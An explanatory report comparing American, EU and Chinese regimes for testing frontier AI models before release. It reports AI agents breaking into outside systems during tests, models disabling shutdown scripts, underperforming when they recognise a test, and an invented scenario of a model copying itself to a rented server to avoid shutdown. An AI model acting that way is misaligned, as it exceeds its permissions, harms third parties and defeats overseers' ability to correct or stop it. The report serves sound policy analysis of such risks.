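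Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. Hale (2026) reported the lawsuit on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The framework was still unpublished a week later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

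### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence, although some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate. CAISI's latest name comes from this change in terminology.

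The Force has no publicly known role in testing models. According to NIST, CAISI's mandate includes leading "unclassified evaluations" and working with a list of agencies that does not include the Force. Two of the Force's members are connected to the classified test through their other jobs. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and Bessent's department helps build the test.

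### The case for secrecy and a single danger

There are good reasons to keep the tasks in a hacking test secret. As with CAISI's private benchmarks, developers cannot train a model on hidden tasks to raise its score, or to lower it and hide a danger. Publishing tasks based on unrepaired flaws would also help attackers. The NSA knows about real attacks and defences that it could never put in a public benchmark, and even Budd, who wanted more openness from CAISI, praised its expertise.

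The case for keeping the threshold secret is weaker. A developer that knew the exact score might try to stay just below it. But Ropes & Gray points out that a developer that does not know the criteria may be unable to tell in advance whether a model will qualify, which makes a release hard to plan. The threshold also does not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards.

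Withholding the framework document is even harder to justify. Rules on who may see a model and how long the government may keep access need not reveal anything about how to break into a computer, and the White House did not classify them. AISI publishes how named American models perform in its simulated networks, which suggests that a government can protect its tests without hiding every result.

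Concentrating on hacking also has advantages. Testers can check objectively whether a model has broken into a system within a 30-day window, while the laboratory trial of novices took eight weeks. Defenders can act on the result straight away by repairing software. A hospital could do much less in the next month if it learned that a model helps people make a biological weapon. A short list of dangers also makes it easier to persuade companies to join a voluntary scheme.

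### The case against

A threshold turns an uncertain measurement into a yes-or-no decision. As an invented example, suppose the secret test has 100 independent tasks and a model qualifies by solving at least 60. A model that would solve 57% of such tasks in the long run has about a 30% chance of qualifying by luck, and one that would solve 63% has about a 23% chance of falling short. Better tools could easily move either model from failing to qualifying. Outsiders cannot check how large the test is, how hard the testers tried or how they treat results near the threshold.

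The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside the agency has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. This would also make it easier to treat companies unequally. If officials could adjust the threshold after seeing a model's score, they could spare a company they favoured or catch one they disliked. No public evidence shows that they have done so, but a company could not easily prove that they had, because the test and threshold are both secret.

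The choice of trusted partners raises a similar problem. If a bank gets a powerful model a month before its rivals, it can repair its systems first and may also find other uses for the model. Without published criteria, a bank the government turns down cannot tell whether it failed a security requirement or lacked the right contacts.

Foreign developers have their own reasons not to volunteer. Ropes & Gray note that giving a model to an American intelligence agency could raise security concerns in the developer's home country. A Chinese company is especially unlikely to volunteer, and once it publishes a model's weights, a waiting period can't control who uses them. SecureWorld argues that GLM-5.2 undermined the case for restricting Mythos by matching it at finding bugs. CAISI's results support a more limited claim, because GLM-5.2 was much worse than Mythos Preview at building working attacks.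 Restricting the stronger model therefore still kept some ability from attackers.

The focus on hacking leaves out other harms that worry the same officials. The Wall Street Journal linked the pause in CAISI's reports to fears about both biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the order's classified test covers only cyberattacks. CAISI still tests for biological and chemical dangers, but the order attaches no threshold or waiting period to those results. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also criticises the framework, based on what has leaked, for apparently omitting many of the main concerns about AI safety.

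Even for hacking, a test of ability misses part of the danger. The break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July happened because agents went beyond their tests, which is a matter of propensity, not ability. Some of the risk also arises before release, while a developer is testing a model or using it internally, so a window tied to the release date may open too late to help.

### Independent assessors

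The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon separate the two jobs by bringing in federally funded research and development centres, non-profit organisations that do long-term research for the government under contract. It names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, specialist staff and experience of cybersecurity work. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess.

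Government agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. The arrangement is modelled on FedRAMP, the federal government's programme for checking the security of cloud computing services before its agencies use them. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

Adding an assessor would take time, and the window lasts at most 30 days. The federation thinks the delay would be manageable because the centres already hold the necessary contracts. The centres' independence is the weaker part of the plan. They have no stake in an AI company's success, but they rely on the Pentagon for work, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. They would be well placed to find a badly designed task or a statistical error, but would find it harder to accuse their sponsor of favouritism. Publishing the assessors' general conclusions, without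 the tasks, would give outsiders some protection against favouritism.

### Making tests compulsory

Even with outside assessors and published criteria, developers would not have to take part. JURIST reported that Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs the House's AI caucus, complained that the order still lets companies release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review". He also criticised the lack of guidance on what happens after a test finds a threat.

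Congress could address both complaints through legislation. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and would fine a company at least $1 million for each day it deployed a system without complying. It covers a much wider range of harms than the executive order, including loss of human control, threats to critical infrastructure, erosion of civil liberties and damage to the labour market.

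That breadth would make the programme harder to run. Testers can measure whether an unreleased model breaks into a simulated network, but they have no comparable test for its effect on jobs, which depends on how thousands of employers use it.

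## European Union: a legal duty to identify risks first

EU law is binding and starts from harm, unlike the voluntary American framework for hacking tests, which starts from what a model can do. Under the AI Act, which became law in 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks that arise from what such models can do. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

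The Act leaves the details to a code of practice. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting and published the code in July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to comply with the Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land.

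### The order of the steps

Before putting a model on the European market, a signatory goes through six steps.

1. Identify the risks. The developer lists the systemic risks that the model could pose.
2. Build scenarios. For each risk, it describes how the harm might come about.
3. Analyse. It gathers evidence such as incident records and expert interviews, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
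4. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, using criteria it has already set out.
5. Reduce any unacceptable risk, then start again from the first step.
6. Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

The developer must use what it has learned about possible harms to design its tests. The tests cover propensities and effects as well as capabilities, and some must be open-ended to catch behaviour that nobody predicted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable.

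Developers may estimate likelihood and severity with a number or a label such as "moderate". They therefore don't have to invent precise figures that nobody could defend, but a vague label is hard to prove wrong.

### Four compulsory risks, and others

Every signatory must examine four risks.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents easier to cause, or more destructive |
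| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated attacks, for example by automating the search for software flaws |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

Signatories must also look for other risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, damage to mental health and sexual images of children. They must also consider past incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel.

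A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The first condition excludes many risks. For example, a developer could conclude that unfair loan decisions, or flattery like GPT-4o's, are not specific to advanced models and drop them from the list. A model's wide reach can strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic, but the risk must still be specific to advanced capabilities.

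### Loss of control, from list to report

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample safety framework based mainly on the code, with blanks for a company to fill in. The following invented example follows one risk through the procedure. A company that has signed the code wants to release a model that can work as an agent for days at a time.

The company must examine loss of control, which is on the compulsory list. Staff look for abilities that could lead to it, such as evading oversight or replicating itself, and tendencies, such as resisting changes to the model's goals. They also consider circumstances, such as whether the model has internet access and how closely people supervise it.

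Staff then write a scenario in which the model finds an employee's login details while doing a long programming job inside the company. It treats an approaching shutdown as an obstacle and copies itself to a rented server to finish the work.

Testers base their tasks on the scenario. One set of tasks measures whether the model can rent a server, copy itself and stay there, much like AISI's self-replication tasks. Another measures propensity: testers leave login details within reach, say nothing about copying, and record how often the model tries to copy itself. They also check whether the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

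The company judges the results against risk tiers. For the four compulsory risks, developers must define these tiers by capabilities, although they may add propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. The code also requires a safety margin, because testers may not have drawn out the model's best performance and the model may improve later. Suppose the company's second tier begins when a model completes 50% of the self-replication tasks. If the new model completes 42% and the margin is ten percentage points, the company treats the model as having reached the second tier.

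That tier requires stronger safeguards. The company limits the agent to approved websites, monitors its actions, and offers it to vetted customers first. It then repeats the assessment with these measures in place. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company must not release the model.

The company's report to the AI Office compares the risk with and without safeguards and includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company normally updates the report at least every six months while the model remains among its most capable. If the agent causes a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must report it within five days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

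The procedure starts from a harm, but the decision still depends largely on a capability score and a threshold the company chose. However, the company must explain why that score matters, so the AI Office can challenge its reasoning as well as the result. The safeguards are probably the weakest part. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined companies' published plans for managing loss-of-control risks and mostly found open research questions instead of working measures.

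### Entry by computing power

These duties apply only to models that the law classes as posing systemic risk, and models usually enter that class without any study of the harm they might cause. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. The law thus uses computing power as a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk.

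A common estimate of the number of operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data needs about 8.4 × 10^24 and falls below it.

This proxy is useful because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The European Commission says developers must notify it once they know they are building one of the most advanced models.

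But the smaller model could be more dangerous if its developer used better data or training methods. The proxy also leaves out computing power spent after training, which improved the newest models' results in AISI's hacking tests. And it doesn't reflect a model's safeguards or who will use it.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a modified model generally counts as new once the modification uses one-third of the computation used to train the original. For the larger model above, that is 4 × 10^24 operations. But Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog, reports that institutions have quickly and materially changed the capabilities of open-weight models with far less computation.

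The threshold also covers models that are no longer at the frontier. The experts who led the drafting of the code intended it for about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months.

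France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to contest the presumption. A higher threshold would spare more companies but also miss more small, efficient models. The drafters suggested that the Commission also explore thresholds based on capability. The Commission prioritised reviewing the threshold in 2026 but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). By April, the Commission had not committed to an update.

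The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models with high-impact capabilities. Somebody has to notice the model first, and in 2025 the drafters complained that nobody at the AI Office had the job of monitoring frontier AI.

### Strong powers, few testers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, and order developers to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block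 market access*, a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

AISI has skilled testers but lacks the AI Office's powers. The Office's own capacity to test models has been in doubt. In 2025 the code's drafters praised its staff but called for many more, with 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They cited AISI's higher pay, faster hiring and active search for talent as an example.

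The AI Office can commission outside experts to evaluate a model, with access to its source code. It has also held a workshop on how qualified and independent evaluators should be, and published the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The code also requires developers to use outside evaluators. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers are exempt if their model is similarly safe to one that already complies or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

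An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 argued that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers report about themselves. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the letter's signatories want the EU to be able to check for itself what developers claim about computing power and test results.

The Commission prefers to begin with technical talks and use its formal powers if the talks are not enough. It first used the new powers in August, when it asked leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

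In October it emerged that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) says in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office had found that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

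On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

### Does the law cover a model that is still in testing?

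The break-ins happened during tests, so the Commission may not have authority over them. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

The Commission interprets its powers broadly. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that developers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Its 2025 guidelines also treat the start of that run as the start of the model's life. This reading fits the purpose of the law, because a developer that has to assess a model before release must do some of that work during development. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

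Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. The Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. The Commission cannot recall an unreleased model. The exception for real-world testing doesn't easily resolve the matter either. An agent that reaches the live internet is operating in real conditions, but its developer may not have meant to test it there.

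The Commission's position is probably strongest when a company later sells the model, because its development is then part of the history of a product on the market. The position is weaker when the model never leaves the company. The second case matters because, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume such models are outside the law. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

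Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office already has the powers it needs but lacks staff, expertise and political backing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, is more concerned with prevention. A company threatened with a market restriction can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. Pandit wants regulators to specify which precautions they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has solved its safety problems.

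### What developers' own frameworks leave out

A duty to identify risks does little if developers look only for dangers they already know about. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers from the non-profit SaferAI examined the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance, all weighted equally. One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

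| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 8% | 18% | 34% |
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% |
| Finding unknown risks | 0% | – | 10% |

No company committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that adversarial testing might reveal some, and Nvidia mentioned tests for "emerging risks", but none set out a method. Nine of the 12 monitored two to four areas, such as hacking and weapons, and most did not explain why they had left others out. Cohere said it excluded self-replication because research on its likelihood was still immature. A signatory with a systemic-risk model could not exclude loss of control for that reason, because the code requires signatories to consider it.

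The researchers graded companies' documents rather than their practice, so a company could score well by promising a process that works badly. They excluded research papers, such as Anthropic's 2022 description of open-ended adversarial testing, because they could not tell whether such work was continuing. SaferAI set a deliberately high standard, and it had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. These limitations do little to explain why all 12 companies scored 0–10% on unknown risks, since a brief description of a method would have earned more. The study does not show whether companies have since done better in their confidential reports to the AI Office.

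### Cost, delay and the simplification law

Some companies have criticised the Act as a burden. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) describes the Commission's guidelines as partly a response to that criticism. The criticism has some merit, because a developer must pay for advanced tests and outside evaluators, and may have to repeat the assessment after a major change. A delay of several weeks also hurts a developer whose lead over competitors lasts only a few months.

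The code makes some allowance for this by letting developers reuse earlier assessments that still apply and letting small companies submit less detailed reports. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, it can also accept an interim report at release and the full one up to 15 working days later. SaferAI's results suggest that developers could do more without inventing new methods. A company that matched the best commitment made by any of the 12 companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

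The EU also passed a simplification law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but the Commission's powers over frontier models still took effect in August. The law mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or judge whether people can repay a loan. The law firm Steptoe gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for these systems and 2 August 2028 for those that fall under existing product laws.

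The delay therefore affects the part of the Act that deals most directly with discrimination. Some organisations will have to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they start using it, but this duty also does not apply until December 2027. The same law set an earlier date for a ban that applies however capable the system is. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of children or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

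## China: approval tests for content and use

China's government lists the harms that companies must test for before they launch a public AI service, whereas the EU's code leaves developers to identify some of the risks themselves. The Chinese tests mostly cover what a chatbot tells people, however capable the underlying model is.

### Filing a service

The duty comes from a 2023 regulation, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services. A company must assess any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most general chatbots. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that supporting documents turn the regulation's general duties into practical requirements.

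One of these documents is now a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. Its text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), describes the assessment in detail. In outline, a company does the following.

1. Check the training data. The company samples each source and rejects any in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters the rest.
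2. Write the questions. It builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out bad answers, and two smaller banks to test when the model refuses.
3. Test the model. People and software each mark a random sample of its answers.
4. File the service. The company submits its assessment to the regulator, which can check the service with the same methods.
5. Keep testing. The company updates the questions at least once a month, monitors the service, and assesses it again after any important change to the model.

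Companies can run the tests themselves. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation of the standard's 2024 predecessor, addresses providers that carry out their own assessments. Regulators and outside testing bodies can also use the new standard's methods.

The State Administration for Market Regulation classes the standard as "recommended", so a company could in principle prove its service safe another way. But the standard exists to support filing, which is compulsory, so a company that ignored the standard would be taking a large risk.

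### The list and the pass marks

The standard names 31 types of risk in five groups and sets a minimum number of questions for each type.

| Group | Types | Minimum questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health |
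| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | 140 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, breaching privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers about medicine or finance |

These minimums add up to 1,130. The company decides what the other 870 questions in a bank of 2,000 are about.

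To pass, a model must give answers free of all 31 risks at least 90% of the time in each of two checks. People mark the answers to at least 1,000 questions in one check, and software marks the answers to at least 1,000 in the other. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a filter added afterwards should not raise the score.

The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Each sample contains at least 300 questions. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids every awkward subject. The questions a model should answer cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, as well as gender, age and health.

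### A service that fails twice

In this invented example, a company tests three versions of a chatbot, using the smallest samples the standard allows.

| Test | Pass mark | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, marked by people | At least 900 of 1,000 | 931 | 942 | 938 |
| Safe answers, marked by software | At least 900 of 1,000 | 924 | 940 | 935 |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | At least 285 of 300 | 279 | 291 | 287 |
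| Refusals of questions it should answer | At most 15 of 300 | 9 | 24 | 14 |
| Result | All four | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Version 1 gives safe answers but refuses only 93% of the questions it should refuse. The company trains it to be more cautious, but version 2 then refuses 8% of legitimate questions. Version 3 passes, although the human markers found a listed risk in 62 of its 1,000 answers. The company wrote the questions to provoke bad answers, so this result doesn't mean that 6% of its everyday answers would be harmful.

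The overall pass rate can also hide a serious weakness. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains only the minimum of 20 about privacy, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. A model that failed all of these would lose only about one percentage point.

### What a pass leaves open

The filing test measures whether a model's outputs comply with the list. This is closer to measuring propensity than capability, since a model that can explain how to break into a bank but declines gets the same mark as one that can't. None of the 31 types explicitly covers hacking or biological weapons, although the entries on terrorism and other illegal content could cover some requests for help with them. Testers don't try to draw out the model's best performance on any task. A model could therefore pass and still have the hacking skill that CAISI measured in GLM-5.2.

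Companies also have a lot of control over how hard the test is. They write the questions, and the standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model before testing it again. A company may therefore train a model on the same questions it later uses to test it. CAISI's private tests are meant to prevent this. The monthly updates help only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

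The standard covers discrimination, which AISI no longer does, but it tests what a model says. A chatbot that insults older people could fail, but the test might miss a system that ranks older job applicants lower without ever producing an offensive sentence. The standard also applies only to services for the public, which excludes a model that a company uses internally, such as the research model involved in OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

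### Rules for companions

In 2026 China finalised a regulation on AI companions, which simulate a friend or partner. According to the University of Cologne, it requires a security assessment covering eight areas when a service launches, when its technology changes significantly, or when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Providers must also warn users who seem to be growing dependent, give everyone a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and let people leave without trying to keep them talking.

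The number of users is a sensible trigger for regulating this kind of harm, because an AI companion built on an old, weak model can still make many people dependent. The EU's threshold for computing power would miss such a product. AISI's survey of British users showed how common such attachments might be, but no company had to act on the result.

The final text is softer than the draft in several places but stricter on children. It bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Enforcement has also become stricter elsewhere, which China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes to rules on labelling AI-generated content and new requirements for particular industries.

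Chinese courts can hold AI companies liable after harm has occurred. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court that makes a provider of generative AI software liable only if it was at fault. The court's commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as a system becomes more autonomous, and the standard is stricter for robots. A company that skipped an obvious test might find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

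### How frontier dangers entered Chinese policy

A separate, non-binding series of documents, the AI Safety Governance Framework, covers hacking, weapons and loss of control. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has published a version every September since 2024 under the guidance of the CAC. The committee also proposed the filing standard.

Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, set out five levels of risk, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in this version about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said on the CAC's website that the main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology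 under human control. China Daily (2025) quotes Wang as calling this a "major leap".

A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) described these dangers much more concretely. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, and broke into real outside systems to improve a test score. It warns that AI lets attackers carry out complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, while defences built on fixed rules fall behind. It acknowledges that open models have weak safeguards, but also criticises closed models because outsiders struggle to check their safety rules.

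The same document calls innovation and development the first priority, and it lists foreign export controls on chips and software among the risks to AI safety. It grades risks by how intelligent a system is, where people use it and how widely they use it. Capability is therefore one of three factors, whereas the American hacking threshold depends on capability alone.

Xi Jinping, China's leader, also raised the risk of loss of control in a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* calls this his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically, but says he may not have meant what AI safety researchers mean by it. Most Chinese policymakers regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

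### Who tests for them

China has no single equivalent of AISI, and several bodies carry out testing. Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association at a summit in France in February 2025, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that they presented it as the country's counterpart to foreign institutes.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested models that write code and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The finding doesn't show how well the models could hack. The think tank also published a report that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. That report came out before the break-ins of July 2026 and before TC260 gave such behaviour a special section in version 3.0.

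In July 2026 the Chinese authorities were also building a safety benchmark for large models. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), the benchmark's subjects include data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Both are closer to the risks the filing standard covers than to those that concern AISI.

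Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, runs its own monitoring platform. In May it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists both updates).

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report from November 2026, went furthest towards the British approach. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the group of Chinese and foreign experts that produced it for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Zeng works at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, but the report does not represent any government's position. Where a harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the group wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment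 and to set thresholds in advance. It considers crime, false information and failures of critical systems more pressing for now, because these have already caused substantial harm.

China's compulsory tests thus leave out the most dangerous abilities, which are discussed only in documents that don't require anyone to test for them. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

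### Z.ai delays a model

When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it withheld the weights for about two weeks because tests had shown the model was skilled at hacking. During that time, selected security partners examined the model in controlled environments. The filing standard would not have required the delay, because it does not cover hacking skill.

Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practise, as Axios reports, so the company intended some improvement. But its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the ability grew faster than expected. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On tests of turning flaws into working attacks, it more than doubled GLM-5.2's results but trailed both American models.

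GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement over GLM-5.2 came from later training. Both models would probably have fallen on the same side of a threshold based on the computing power used for the original training run.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI called Z.ai the first Chinese developer to justify such a delay publicly on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The delay gave Z.ai's partners time to prepare and Z.ai time to strengthen the model's safeguards, though Anthropic's researchers still got past those safeguards in most of their tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that the delay was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

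The government has tolerated open releases of this kind. Tech Policy Press infers from the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. It also describes benefits to China, including the use of Chinese technology in workplaces around the world. Concordia AI believes that October's new export controls on AI did not end open releases.

Other companies have since become more cautious. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model. In the company's own tests, M4 had broken modern encryption schemes and attacked MiniMax's infrastructure. MiniMax will offer the restricted abilities only to selected research institutions in China. In December, DeepSeek published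 a policy with stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models.

### Censorship or safety testing?

Critics regard the filing system as censorship presented as a safety measure. CSET, which translated the standard, concludes that China's generative AI standards reflect the leadership's fear of content the Communist Party finds objectionable. China Media Project describes an earlier TC260 standard as instructions for building a "clean" dataset without sensitive political content.

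The details of the test strongly support this reading. Companies must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each type of risk under "socialist core values" and 100 for each type of discrimination. The other three groups have no minimum. The test also limits refusals, so it shapes what models say about politics as well as what they leave out. A chatbot that politely declined to discuss the political system would fail, so it has to answer, and the answer must not harm the national image.

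On a more favourable reading, China has the most extensive compulsory testing in force. AISI and the American agencies depend on companies' cooperation, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models of systemic risk apply only to the largest developers. China's filing rule covers ordinary public chatbots before they launch, including those built on modest models. Of the 31 types of risk, eight are in the political group, which also includes terrorism and pornography. The other 23 include harms that most governments would recognise, such as a chatbot revealing someone's private data.

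It is easier to show how much the rules cover than whether they work. CSET's editors doubt that the standard's stricter measures are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, and found published safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6%. Nine had results by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested the others privately. The count also begins two years before the filing rule and includes models as well as public services, so it is evidence of secrecy but not a good measure of how many services skipped a compulsory test.

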